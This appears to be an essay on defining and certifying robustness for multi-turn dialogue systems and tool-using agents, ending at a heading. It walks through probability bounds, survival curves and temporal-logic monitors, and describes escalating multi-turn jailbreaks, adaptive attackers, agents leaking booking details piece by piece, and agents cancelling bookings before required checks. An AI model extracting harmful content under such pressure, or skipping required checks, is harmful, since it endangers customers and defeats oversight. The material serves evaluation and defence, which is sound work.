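# Defining robustness for multi-turn dialogues and agent trajectories

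## What robustness means for one response, and what changes over many steps

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. The usual definitions fit programs that take one input and return one output, such as an image classifier that labels a photograph "car". A dialogue system, by contrast, exchanges many messages with a user, and an agent is a language model that can also look up records, make bookings or change files on the user's behalf. Both act repeatedly within one session, and each action alters what they receive next. A definition of robustness for these systems must specify what a tester judges, which changes the system must withstand, and how failures at separate steps add up.

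### One input, one output

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness as an AI system's capacity to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" in their technical report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). A note extends the definition beyond changes in input data to hardware failure and other circumstances.

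No real system maintains its performance under all circumstances, so anyone who applies the definition has to narrow it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines how to do this for the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act. It starts from the intuition that small changes in input should cause only small changes in output, which leaves open how small the input change must be, which output matters, and how much variation is tolerable. The paper sorts the missing information into "robustness of what" (the aspect of performance that must stay stable) and "robustness to what" (the perturbations, or specified changes, under which the system is tested). The answers depend on the use. For example, protection against deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter for an epidemiologist's model of a virus.

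For a classifier, both answers fit on one line. Let f be the classifier, x an input, d a measure of distance between inputs and ε a small number. The classifier is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The label must stay the same for every input within distance ε of the original. In the second part of the same series, ISO/IEC (2023) give the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels as a car. The property requires the network to give the same label when the picture is rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. This guarantee is local because it covers only this photograph. A global property covers all possible inputs but is harder to write down. It suits an air traffic collision avoidance system, whose inputs, unlike single pixels, have meanings and therefore sensible ranges.

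The formula has no term for correctness, so a classifier that labels every picture "car" satisfies it perfectly. ISO/IEC therefore distinguish robustness from stability, which is how much the outcome changes when the input varies, and a system can have either one without the other. They still regard stability as a strong indicator of robustness, which is reasonable for classifiers but much less so for systems that write text.

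### From one right answer to an acceptable set

A language model can be both robust and unstable. If a user asks twice whether a ticket is refundable, the model will usually word its two answers differently because it picks its words partly at random. The condition f(x′) = f(x) then fails even though the question hasn't changed and both answers may be right. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) requires accurate and relevant responses however the user phrases the question, rather than one fixed output.

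In symbols, membership replaces equality. Write g for the text generator, Δ(x) for the permitted perturbations of x, and A(x) for the acceptable set, which contains every response that counts as correct for x. The requirement becomes

g(x′) ∈ A(x′) for every x′ in Δ(x).

The set on the left-hand line is A(x′), the set of acceptable responses to the changed input. If a rephrasing preserves the meaning, A(x′) is the same as A(x). But the similarity of two inputs' wording is a poor guide to whether the response should stay the same. If a customer writes "change my flight" instead of "cancel my flight", only one word differs, but the acceptable responses are different, so a system that keeps its earlier answer has failed.

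Deciding whether a given response belongs to the set A(x) can be very hard. Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behavior a test oracle, and the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys this problem and formalizes an oracle as a predicate D that accepts or rejects a sequence of stimuli and observed responses. D may be partial, giving no verdict on some sequences, while a probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. The survey also defines a ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that is always right. D is sound if it accepts only what G accepts, and complete if it accepts everything that G accepts. An oracle that accepts only replies identical to a reference answer is sound (if the reference answer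 is right) but far from complete. One that accepts every reply is complete but useless, because it never rejects an incorrect reply.

A tester can take an oracle from a formal specification, derive one from an earlier version of the program or from known relations between its outputs, or check for faults that are wrong in any program, such as crashes. If none of these is possible, a person has to judge the output. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived ones, and 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle exists. Customer conversations tend to fall into this last group, which is the least studied.

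A tester checks a classifier's local robustness by comparing two labels, f(x) and f(x′), with the classifier's output on the original input as the reference. The tester needs the true label only to confirm that the original output was correct. Comparing outputs directly is not enough for a text generator, because two different replies may both be acceptable, and two nearly identical replies may state different refund amounts.

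### A multi-step property in the ISO/IEC series

The 24029 series has three parts. The 2021 report gives an overview of existing methods, sorting them into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2, published as an international standard in 2023, covers formal methods. An engineer models the system mathematically, states a requirement and applies a tool such as a solver, which produces a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. ISO/IEC's example is whether a change to any one pixel can alter the label "car", which is either true or false for a given network and image. ISO still list Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development. ISO/IEC's draft Part 3 (2025) dates from December 2025, and the project record gives 28 April 2026 as the close of the public enquiry.

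Part 2 defines four properties. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same over a set of inputs, and sensitivity is the extent to which it varies, usually checked against a threshold. Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output, so that an expert can check, for instance, whether a network recognizes a vehicle by its wheels. These three properties relate inputs to outputs. The fourth is reachability, which ISO/IEC describe as the "multi-step performance of the network in conjunction with its operating environment". It is the closest thing in the series to a definition of robustness for agents.

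An engineer must specify more for a reachability claim than for a stability claim: a set of initial states, an environment model that describes how each of the agent's actions affects its next state, and a set of states that the agent must avoid or must reach. In a deterministic environment, the claim is about whether the agent, controlled by the network, can get from the initial states into that set. In a stochastic environment, it is about the probability of getting there. For an aircraft collision avoidance network, the states to avoid are collisions. A steering command that looks harmless on its own may still be part of a sequence that ends in a collision, which is why ISO/IEC value reachability for safety properties "that go beyond input-output properties".

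The notion is harder to apply to conversations. Engineers can write equations of motion for an aircraft, but nobody has equations for a customer, so testers must use real people or a simulated user. They must also decide what a state contains. The airline's database shows that a booking was canceled, but the state must also include a record of past checks to show that it was canceled before anyone checked the customer's identity.

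The draft Part 3 treats reachability as a variation of stability or sensitivity with the agent "in a loop", where the tested inputs form a coherent sequence over time. It warns that sampling can miss the sequences that lead to a failure state, so it advises using statistical methods on the space of sequences only when the output space has few enough dimensions and the tester samples enough sequences to cover it. A language model that can write any sentence is far from meeting that condition. The warning applies to claims of coverage, because sampling cannot establish that no path to failure exists. A tester can still estimate how often an agent fails under one fixed way of drawing customers and tool results, because the sampling error of that estimate depends on the number of runs and not on how many sentences the agent could write.

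### An airline agent

For example, a customer may want an airline's booking agent to cancel a booking and issue a refund. The airline's rules require the agent to verify the customer's identity and read the reservation before it cancels anything, since some fares do not allow cancellation. This resembles the airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, and its successor, τ²-bench. In the τ²-bench runs of *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), the simulated customer may at first say only "I need to cancel a booking", without giving a name or reservation number, and the agent has to find out the rest.

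In a smooth run, the agent might ask for the customer's details, receive a user ID and a reservation number, and look up the user's record to verify the customer's identity. It would then read the reservation, cancel it, issue the refund and tell the customer what it has done. This run has two turns, where a turn is one user message and the system's reply to it. It has six steps, where a step is one action of the agent (a tool call or a message) and the observation that follows. The trajectory is the whole recorded sequence of messages, actions and observations. The horizon is the number of turns or steps that a claim about the agent covers; the τ²-bench runs just mentioned allow up to 100 turns. The end state is the condition of the database when the run stops.

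The environment is everything outside the agent, and the state is the environment's condition at a given moment. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the state in τ-bench into a snapshot of the database and the hidden context of the user, such as identity and the preferences revealed so far. Database tools respond deterministically, but the reply to a message is random because a simulated user writes it and may disclose only part of what the agent needs. The agent never sees the full state and must act on what it has observed, a situation called a partially observable Markov decision process.

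The agent's policy, in the technical sense, is its way of choosing the next action given everything it has seen so far. (The airline's own requirements are "the rules" from here on, to keep the two apart.) Write π for the policy and E for the environment, o₀ for the opening message, aₜ for the action at step t and oₜ for the observation that follows. Let hₜ₋₁ stand for everything recorded before step t. The probability of a trajectory w = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T) is then the probability of the opening message multiplied, for each step t from 1 to T, by

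π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) × E(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The π factor is the probability that the agent acts as it did, and the E factor is the probability that the environment responds as it did. A classifier has only the π factor, and no further steps follow its output.

### Where the single-response definition breaks

The local definition uses a small ball around one input x. The airline run has no single x, because a change can enter at any step. The customer may phrase the opening differently. The reservation lookup may time out, or return the same record with its fields in another order. After the agent has read the reservation, the customer may decide to cancel for only one of two passengers. A perturbation of such a run is a change to the environment, which may take effect late or only if the agent takes a particular action. The customer's change of mind should clearly affect the result, though some of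 the other changes should not.

Later inputs also depend on earlier outputs. Suppose the tester rewords only the opening message, and the agent now asks for an email address instead of a user ID. The customer's reply differs, and so does the next tool call. By the third step the two runs may share hardly any text, even though the tester made one small change and the agent may be handling both correctly. A step-by-step comparison would show differences everywhere. The tester can't reuse the customer's recorded replies either, because a user ID does not answer a question about email. The stability tests in the draft Part 3 treat each input as independent of the others, which is not the case here.

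Many different paths are correct, even without any change in wording. For example, an agent may need to verify the customer's identity, read the reservation, cancel it and issue a refund. If the rules require only that the first two actions come before the cancellation and the refund comes after it, two orders are acceptable. Adding one harmless lookup at any of the five possible positions gives ten acceptable sequences, not counting the different ways to word a message. The formalism of Barr and colleagues allows for this because its oracle judges whole sequences and can accept several orderings of the same activities. It leaves open how to obtain such an oracle for a conversation.

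### A template for whole runs

A definition that survives these difficulties has to speak of probabilities and of whole runs. Let Δ be the set of permitted perturbations, and let δ be one of them. E_δ is the environment with that change in it, and A_δ is the set of runs that are acceptable under it. An agent with policy π is robust over a horizon of H steps, with tolerance β, if

for every δ in Δ, Pr(w ∈ A_δ) ≥ 1 − β,

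where w is a run of at most H steps that the agent produces in E_δ. With β = 0.05, the airline agent may fail with a probability of at most one in twenty under each permitted change.

The older definitions are special cases of this template. It reduces to local robustness of a classifier when the horizon is one step, β is zero, Δ contains the inputs within distance ε of x, and the acceptable set contains only the label f(x). If the acceptable runs are those that never enter a failure state, the template expresses reachability in a stochastic environment.

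To apply the template to a particular agent, a tester has to choose the acceptable set, the set Δ and the horizon. The acceptable set depends on whether the tester judges single actions, the whole path or the result. Δ depends on which changes the agent can fairly be expected to handle, and a broad or narrow choice can by itself decide whether the agent passes. The horizon matters because an agent that meets the requirement over six steps may fail to meet it over sixty.

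The template requires success under each perturbation separately. One method in the draft Part 3 is similar in that it counts a network as robust when the estimated probability of a violation stays below a preset threshold, but that estimate can pool many perturbations. Suppose the customer's request has ten equally frequent rewordings, nine of which never cause a failure, while the tenth causes one in 20 percent of runs. The pooled failure rate is 2 percent, which is below a 5 percent threshold, but the agent still violates the template with β = 0.05. The phrase "maintain its level of performance" also suggests a comparison with undisturbed conditions. An agent that succeeds in 60 percent of runs with or without perturbations has maintained its level of performance, but it would fail any template with β below 0.4.

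Most of the disagreement in the field is about what to judge. For example, evaluators could disagree about a run in which the agent cancels the right booking and refunds the right amount, but only afterwards verifies that the customer was entitled to make the request.

Under an output-based definition, a judge evaluates the text or action at each step and the verdicts are combined, as in k-turn robustness for dialogues. The cancellation fails at the step where the agent makes it, if the judge can see the earlier steps. A trajectory specification is a rule about the order and content of the steps, and the run as a whole violates it because verification came too late. The run passes under an outcome-based definition, which covers only the end state, because the database is exactly as it should be.

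## Judging each turn and multiplying the results

An airline that uses an output-based definition checks every message and tool call its agent produces, and a run passes only if all of them pass. The simplest way to estimate the pass rate for a whole conversation is to multiply the pass rates for its turns. If the agent has a probability of at least 0.95 of following the rules at each turn, whatever happened earlier, it has a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, of following them for two turns in a row.

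### The case for starting with single turns

This approach can use existing methods for one input and one output. *BEAVER* (2025), for example, describes a verifier that computes guaranteed bounds on a language model's behavior for a single prompt, then builds larger claims from those bounds. In one application, it checked 300 prompts per task and found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models. That claim covers many prompts rather than many turns. But a language model receives the conversation so far as one long prompt, so a method for single prompts can in principle also assess the tenth reply in a conversation.

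Judging each turn also shows a developer which decision to correct, such as a cancellation that came before the identity check.

The main advantage of judging each turn, though, is that it can give a worst-case guarantee. A per-turn probability that holds for the least favorable history and message supports a claim about every sequence of messages, including those from a customer who adapts to the agent's replies, whereas recorded conversations support claims only about similar customers.

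### k-turn certified robustness

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, give this idea a formal definition. Their concern is a user who tries, over several turns, to get harmful content out of a model. The state sₜ summarizes the conversation after turn t; in practice it is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. A safety predicate, Safe, labels each state safe or unsafe. The adversary follows a strategy ν, which picks each user message after seeing the current state, but the message must stay within a distance ε of a reference message. Starting from a safe state s₀, the k-turn certified robustness is

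ρₖ = inf over ν of Pr(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ are all safe).

The infimum is the lowest probability that any permitted strategy can reach or approach. In terms of the earlier template, the acceptable runs are those that never leave the safe states. The model is robust over k turns with tolerance β if ρₖ ≥ 1 − β.

Liu and colleagues present the dialogue as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this framework for agents such as game players and robots. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In the state-adversarial version, an adversary shows the agent a false state but does not change the true one. For instance, a car may steer into a wall because its GPS gives the wrong position.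 Zhang and colleagues prove that a recursive equation gives the worst-case performance of any fixed policy, and that there may be no policy that is best in every state.

They also derive a long-run guarantee from a single-step one by showing that the total loss cannot exceed a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that the adversary can cause at one step. The constant is large, so the guarantee can rule out very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step's reward count for 1 percent less than the previous one's, a change of 0.01 in action probabilities allows a loss of up to 198 times the largest one-step reward, and the total can never vary by more than 200 times that reward.

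Conversations fit the state-adversarial framework awkwardly. An airline agent has a false observation if a reservation lookup wrongly lists a fare as refundable, but the task itself changes if the customer decides to cancel for only one passenger. The adversary's messages in Liu and colleagues' model likewise change the true state, because they become part of the conversation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the state-adversarial framework with the robust Markov decision process, in which the adversary picks the worst transition probabilities. The product bound still holds when messages change the true state, because its proof relies only on the probability of staying safe for one more turn.

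Let p be the lowest such probability over all safe states and all permitted messages. Then

ρₖ ≥ pᵏ.

The proof uses the chain rule of probability, so the turns need not be independent. If the conversation is in a safe state, the next state is safe with probability at least p, regardless of the history and what the adversary does. Each turn therefore multiplies the probability that the conversation has stayed safe by at least p.

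With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.60 for 10 turns, 0.36 for 20 and 0.08 for 50. An airline that wants a guarantee of at least 0.90 would get it for only two turns. To cover 50 turns, it would need a p of about 0.998, or roughly one failure in 475 turns under the worst conditions.

The bound is often pessimistic because it treats the conversation as if it returned to its most vulnerable state after every turn. However, no better bound follows from p alone. Liu and colleagues prove this with an artificial system that picks a new state at random after each turn and lands in the safe region with probability p, regardless of what anyone says. The turns are independent, so ρₖ equals pᵏ exactly. A stronger guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the structure of conversations, and the paper proposes two.

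### Conversational modes

The first assumption is that conversations stay within one region of the embedding space for several turns and only occasionally move to another. Liu and colleagues call these regions modes. Let a be the lowest probability that a turn within a mode leaves the conversation both safe and in that mode, and let c be the lowest probability that a turn leading into another mode ends safely. If the modes do not overlap and k turns include τ transitions, the guarantee becomes

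aᵏ⁻ᵗ × cᵗ, with t = τ.

The paper's example has 20 turns, three transitions, a = 0.98 and c = 0.7. The result is about 0.243, twice the product bound of 0.122 at p = 0.9.

These numbers do not fit the paper's definitions. Since p is the minimum over all safe states and permitted messages, it also covers the turns that change mode, so p cannot exceed c. If the worst-case probability of a safe transition is 0.7, p is at most 0.7 and the product bound is at most 0.0008. If p is 0.9, c is at least 0.9 and the mode-based guarantee rises to about 0.52. Either correction makes the advantage of modes larger than the paper's factor of two.

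But that advantage depends on the dialogue having only three transitions. Because the adversary writes the messages, they may be able to switch between two modes at every turn if the modes allow movement in both directions. The guarantee then falls to c²⁰, which is no better than the product bound when transitions are the weakest point. An airline could limit the switching, for example with software that leads each customer once through identification, cancellation and refund, but an open-ended chatbot has no such limit.

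### Safety persistence

The second assumption concerns the safety margin, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has safety persistence if, for every safe state and every permitted message, there is a probability of at least q (β in the paper) that the next state is safe and its margin is at least 1 − α times the previous one. Liu and colleagues prove that ρₖ ≥ qᵏ and present this as an improvement whenever q > p.

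That can never happen. A turn that ends safely with enough margin is, among other things, a turn that ends safely. For every safe state and every permitted message,

q ≤ Pr(safe and enough margin) ≤ Pr(safe).

The inequality also holds for the state and message that make the last probability smallest, so q ≤ p and qᵏ ≤ pᵏ. The paper assumes that every safe state has a positive margin, so there are no exceptions, and the theorem, though true, never improves on the product bound.

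The same error affects the paper's advice on conversation length. In its example, q = 0.98 supports five turns at a 90 percent guarantee, while p = 0.9 supports one. But if q is 0.98, p must be at least 0.98, so the product bound also supports at least five turns.

The proof does not use the idea that a conversation far from danger should be safer than one at the edge, because it applies the same q everywhere and requires only that the margin stay above zero. A useful version would let the probability depend on the margin. Suppose that p is 0.9 near the boundary, but that whenever the margin is at least 0.5, a turn ends safely and keeps 90 percent of the margin with a probability of 0.99. A conversation that starts with a margin of 1 begins its seventh turn with at least 0.53, so the guarantee for seven turns is 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, compared with 0.48 from the product bound. Liu and colleagues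 neither prove nor test a result of this kind.

The final method combines the two assumptions. Its formula multiplies out to the mode-based guarantee times one factor of q per transition, so the combined guarantee can equal the mode-based one but never exceed it. The reported results have the opposite order. For one model over five turns, they are 0.36 for the combined method and 0.34 for modes alone. The published algorithm does not explain this either, because it assigns zero to every mode except the starting one and then takes minimums. With several separate modes, a literal implementation would return zero for the combined bound.

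### Results on six models

Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024, all far behind current ones, with 150 harmful requests. To get the observed figures below, they ran 100 scripted conversations per setting, each escalating from harmless to harmful requests, and counted those that stayed safe throughout.

| Model | pᵏ, 5 turns | Reported bound, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | pᵏ, 10 turns | Reported bound, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
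|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

For LLaMA-2-7B, the reported bound fell to 0.05 at 15 turns and 0.02 at 20 turns, when 22 percent of conversations were still safe. So even the more generous figures have little practical use after 10 turns.

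The observed rates are always above the bounds, which Liu and colleagues take as confirmation. This is weak evidence, since a few scripted attacks may not include the worst one, and a bound of zero would pass the same test. Their estimates of per-turn safety can also miss the worst case, because they come from the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts per mode, which can be high even if one particular edit reliably causes a failure. Averaging over random edits also explains how the estimate of q for LLaMA-2-7B (0.79) could exceed the value of p (0.78).

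The formal claim covers only changes of up to five characters per message, and the escalating conversations involve much larger changes. Character edits are also a poor measure of what a customter might say. Three edits turn "cancel" into "change", which is a different request, while politely rewording a request to cancel takes far more than five. The risk that a small edit changes the correct response matters less for harmful requests, because a misspelled harmful request still calls for a refusal.

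The oracle in these tests was a list of patterns. A reply with a phrase such as "I cannot" counted as safe, and a reply without one counted as unsafe if it contained a listed expression such as "how to make". The oracle could therefore label an innocent recipe unsafe and a refusal followed by harmful instructions safe. False alarms may account for part of the decline with length, because the longer conversations contained extra harmless turns, each of which could trigger the list. With a neural classifier in place of the list, LLaMA-2-7B had a five-turn bound of 0.33 and an observed rate of 59 percent.

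### When every turn passes and the run fails

A better detector would still miss some failures if it read one reply at a time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which each exchange stays below the risk threshold while the session as a whole becomes unsafe, and calls this conversational risk accumulation. For example, an airline agent might reveal a passenger's departure city in one reply, the travel date in another and part of the booking reference in a third. Each disclosure could be acceptable alone, but together they might let a stranger take over the booking. If all three replies get perfect scores, multiplying them gives the conversation a perfect score too. The definition of Liu and colleagues can avoid this if the safety predicate covers the whole history, but the tester then needs an oracle for conversations and loses the convenience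 of judging single replies.

Multiplication can also be too strict. If the agent opens the wrong reservation, notices the mistake and opens the right one, the run contains a bad step but may still serve the customer well. Treating every failure as final makes sense for the release of dangerous information, which nobody can take back, but much less sense for an unnecessary lookup. Moreover, an agent that refuses every request has a k-turn robustness of 1 because it never enters an unsafe state, even though no customer gets a refund.

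Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the strictness by certifying the total reward of a run instead of each action. In the video game Pong, the paddle's movements matter most when the ball is approaching, so their guarantee allows other movements to change under attack. The agent adds random noise to everything it observes, and the tester measures the probability P that this noisy agent reaches a target reward without an adversary. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the adversary's changes over the whole run have a total size of at most B, the agent still reaches the target with a probability of at least

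Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For P = 0.95 and B = σ/2, this is about 0.87. The number of steps does not appear in the formula, because P already describes a complete run and B is a budget for all steps together. The adversary of Liu and colleagues gets a new budget at every turn. Under Kumar and colleagues' measure of size, a fixed budget per step would make B grow with the square root of the number of steps.

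The result also qualifies the argument that single-input methods carry over. An adversary in a long run can react to the noise in earlier steps, which invalidates the standard proof for classifiers, so Kumar and colleagues had to prove a new version of the statistical lemma behind it. Their method suits numerical observations such as images, but not text, because normally distributed noise can't be added to words.

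In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability instead of the worst case. They argue that some conversation will draw a catastrophic reply from any language model, so knowing that one exists helps little in judging which model is safer. They define a probability distribution over conversations, sample from it and have a judge model check each reply. They then compute a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability that at least one reply in a conversation is catastrophic. In one of their distributions, the simulated attacker adapts depending on whether the model has just refused. The lower end of the interval reached 70 percent for the worst model. Each sample is a complete conversation, so the method does not need to multiply results across turns. It predates the statement by Liu and colleagues that no earlier method provides certified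 multi-turn robustness, so that statement is defensible only for worst-case claims.

### Survival curves over turns

Testers can also keep the turn-by-turn view and replace the worst case with observed failures. Medical researchers use survival curves to show what share of patients are still alive after each year. For a dialogue system, the curve S(t) is the probability that the first failure comes later than turn t. The hazard λₜ is the chance of failing at turn t after no earlier failure. As Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) set out in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, the two are linked by

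S(t) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ).

A survival curve has a separate hazard for each turn, so it can become flatter or steeper as a conversation goes on. The certificate pᵏ has the same form but uses the worst-case hazard, 1 − p, at every turn.

Testers usually estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which handles conversations of different lengths. At each turn, the tester divides the number of new failures by the number of conversations that have reached that turn without failing. Suppose 4 of 100 conversations fail at the first turn and another 16 end there without a failure, which statisticians call being right-censored. If 8 of the remaining 80 fail at the second turn, the estimated probability of getting through both turns without a failure is 0.96 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Counting the 88 conversations without a failure would give 0.88, because it treats those that ended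 early as if they had survived the second turn.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this estimate to models that answer questions about images in dialogues of up to 10 turns. They compared a base model with a version they trained on multi-turn attacks. An automatic judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3, and the first score below 2 counted as the failure. The estimated probability of completing 10 turns without a failure was 0.04 for the base model and 0.71 for the trained one.

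The judge is instructed to score a bare refusal 0, so a model could fail on safety by declining a harmful request too curtly. With the threshold at 0, only replies the judge scored as harmful count as failures, and the probabilities become 0.09 and 0.80. The ranking stays the same, but the height of the curve depends on what the oracle counts as a failure.

Hu and colleagues' results also show why conversation length matters. For the smaller base model, about 18 percent of dialogues contained no unsafe reply, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival through turn 8 was only 6 percent. The dialogues averaged 6.3 turns, and many short ones probably ended before the model had a chance to fail. Single-prompt tests were even less informative about long conversations. After training with one existing safety method, the smaller model passed 73 percent of single-prompt tests and 27 percent of multi-turn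 dialogues, although the prompts and pass criteria also differed. An estimate of p based only on opening messages could therefore be much too high.

Survival curves work for agents as well as for chat. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) ran 84,540 trajectories in which an agent could wait up to 20 steps for a larger reward or take a smaller one immediately. Taking the smaller reward counted as failure. About 6 percent failed at the start. If that rate had held at every step, only 28 percent would have lasted all 20, but more than 80 percent did. Li and colleagues challenged nine models' correct answers over eight turns and likewise found that the hazard depended on the earlier conversation.

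A survival curve depends on the test conversations as well as the model. Hu and colleagues note that the later messages in their dialogues are also more cunningly written, so a falling curve reflects harder questions as well as greater length. The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that conversations that end early would have had the same risk of failure as those that continue. This is reasonable if a script fixes the length in advance, but doubtful if, for example, an airline's customers hang up when the agent starts to confuse their bookings. Those conversations end just before the failure would be recorded, which makes the curve look better than it should.

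## Judging the whole trajectory against a written specification

Some of the airline's rules, such as "never cancel before reading the reservation", concern the order of the agent's actions. A tester may be unable to tell from the cancellation call or the final database whether the agent obeyed such a rule, and so must examine the sequence of steps.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail test in which a customer asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without confirming the customer's identity, although a second model was checking its output against the shop's policy. Looking up orders is part of the agent's job, so the call was wrong only because the identity check was missing. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu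 and Nuzzo, 2026) presents four violating runs built entirely from calls that also occur in compliant runs, so a checker that looks at each call in isolation cannot catch any of them. In one, the agent issued a refund before checking the policy. In another, it made a third transfer when the rules allowed two.

A judge who remembers the earlier steps can catch a cancellation that comes too early, but omissions are harder to catch. If the agent cancels the booking and never issues the refund, no single step is wrong, because the refund could still have come after any of them. The failure is visible only in the whole run, which is the best reason for judging trajectories. Using a written rule also avoids having to list every acceptable path, because any path that obeys the rule passes.

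### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences. Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for computer programs, and the original version describes infinite sequences. A conversation with an airline ends, so the version for finite sequences, LTLf, suits agents better. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines its exact meaning.

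A trace reduces a trajectory to the facts that the rules mention. Three facts are enough here: whether a step reads the reservation (read), cancels it (cancel) or refunds it (refund). Each is true or false at every step. Formulas combine them with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four temporal operators. At a given step of a trace:

- X φ ("next") holds if there is a next step and φ holds there.
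- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now until just before then.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Two of the airline's rules then look like this:

Reading rule: (¬cancel U read) ∨ G ¬cancel

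Refund rule: G (cancel → F refund)

The reading rule forbids cancellation until the agent has read the reservation. Its second half allows runs with no cancellation. Without it, an agent that only answered a question about baggage would break the rule, because "until" requires the reading to happen at some point. The refund rule requires a refund at some point after every cancellation.

A temporal logic formula can mean something different on a finite trace than on an infinite one. On an infinite trace, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step. So if an engineer writes G F confirm to make an agent confirm regularly, an agent that confirms only once, at the last step, would satisfy the rule.

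### Two runs through an automaton

Software can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace step by step, is always in exactly one state, and accepts or rejects the trace at the end. According to *DeepDFA* (2026), the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula in the worst case but is often small in practice. The automaton for the two airline rules together has four states and starts in "Unread".

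| State | read leads to | cancel leads to | refund leads to | Any other step leads to | Accepts if the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | Clear | Broken | Unread | Unread | Yes |
| Clear | Clear | Refund owed | Clear | Clear | Yes |
| Refund owed | Refund owed | Refund owed | Clear | Refund owed | No |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | No |

In the smooth run, the automaton stays in "Unread" while the agent asks for the customer's details and looks up their record. It moves to "Clear" when the agent reads the reservation, to "Refund owed" when the agent cancels it, and back to "Clear" when the agent issues the refund. The closing message doesn't change the state, and the automaton accepts the run.

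Suppose the agent takes the same six actions but cancels right after looking up the customer, and only then reads the reservation, issues the refund and reports back. The cancellation at the third step moves the automaton to "Broken", and no later step leads out of that state.

The table also reveals gaps in the rules. An agent that issues a refund without canceling anything stays in "Unread" and passes. With two reservations, reading one would permit the agent to cancel the other, because the facts carry no reservation numbers. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, close this second gap with variables that range over tool calls. One of their airline rules reads

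∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true.

Every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that checked the same reservation number and confirmed that the passenger had not flown any part of the trip.

### When a violation becomes visible

The reading rule is a safety property, and the refund rule is closer to a liveness property. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that a safety property rules out "bad things", a liveness property requires "good things", and every property of single traces is a combination of the two.

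More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every violating trace has a beginning that no continuation can repair. The violation happens at the step that completes this beginning, so a monitor that follows the automaton can detect it there. The monitor can also check a proposed tool call before it takes effect, and block the cancellation while the booking still exists. This check works only if the rule depends on facts available before the call. If a rule concerns the result of a call, the monitor can withhold the result from the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

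An unfinished run can always go on to satisfy a liveness property, so Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, satisfied so far and violated so far. After the cancellation, the refund rule is violated so far, and it becomes a definite violation only if the session ends without a refund. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "liveness" is an awkward name here, since mathematicians often reserve it for properties that no finite run can decide.

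A deadline lets a monitor detect most broken obligations sooner. If the refund must be the next action after the cancellation, the monitor can reject any other action at that point, and only a run that stops right after the cancellation needs a final check.

### Acceptable runs and invariant behavior

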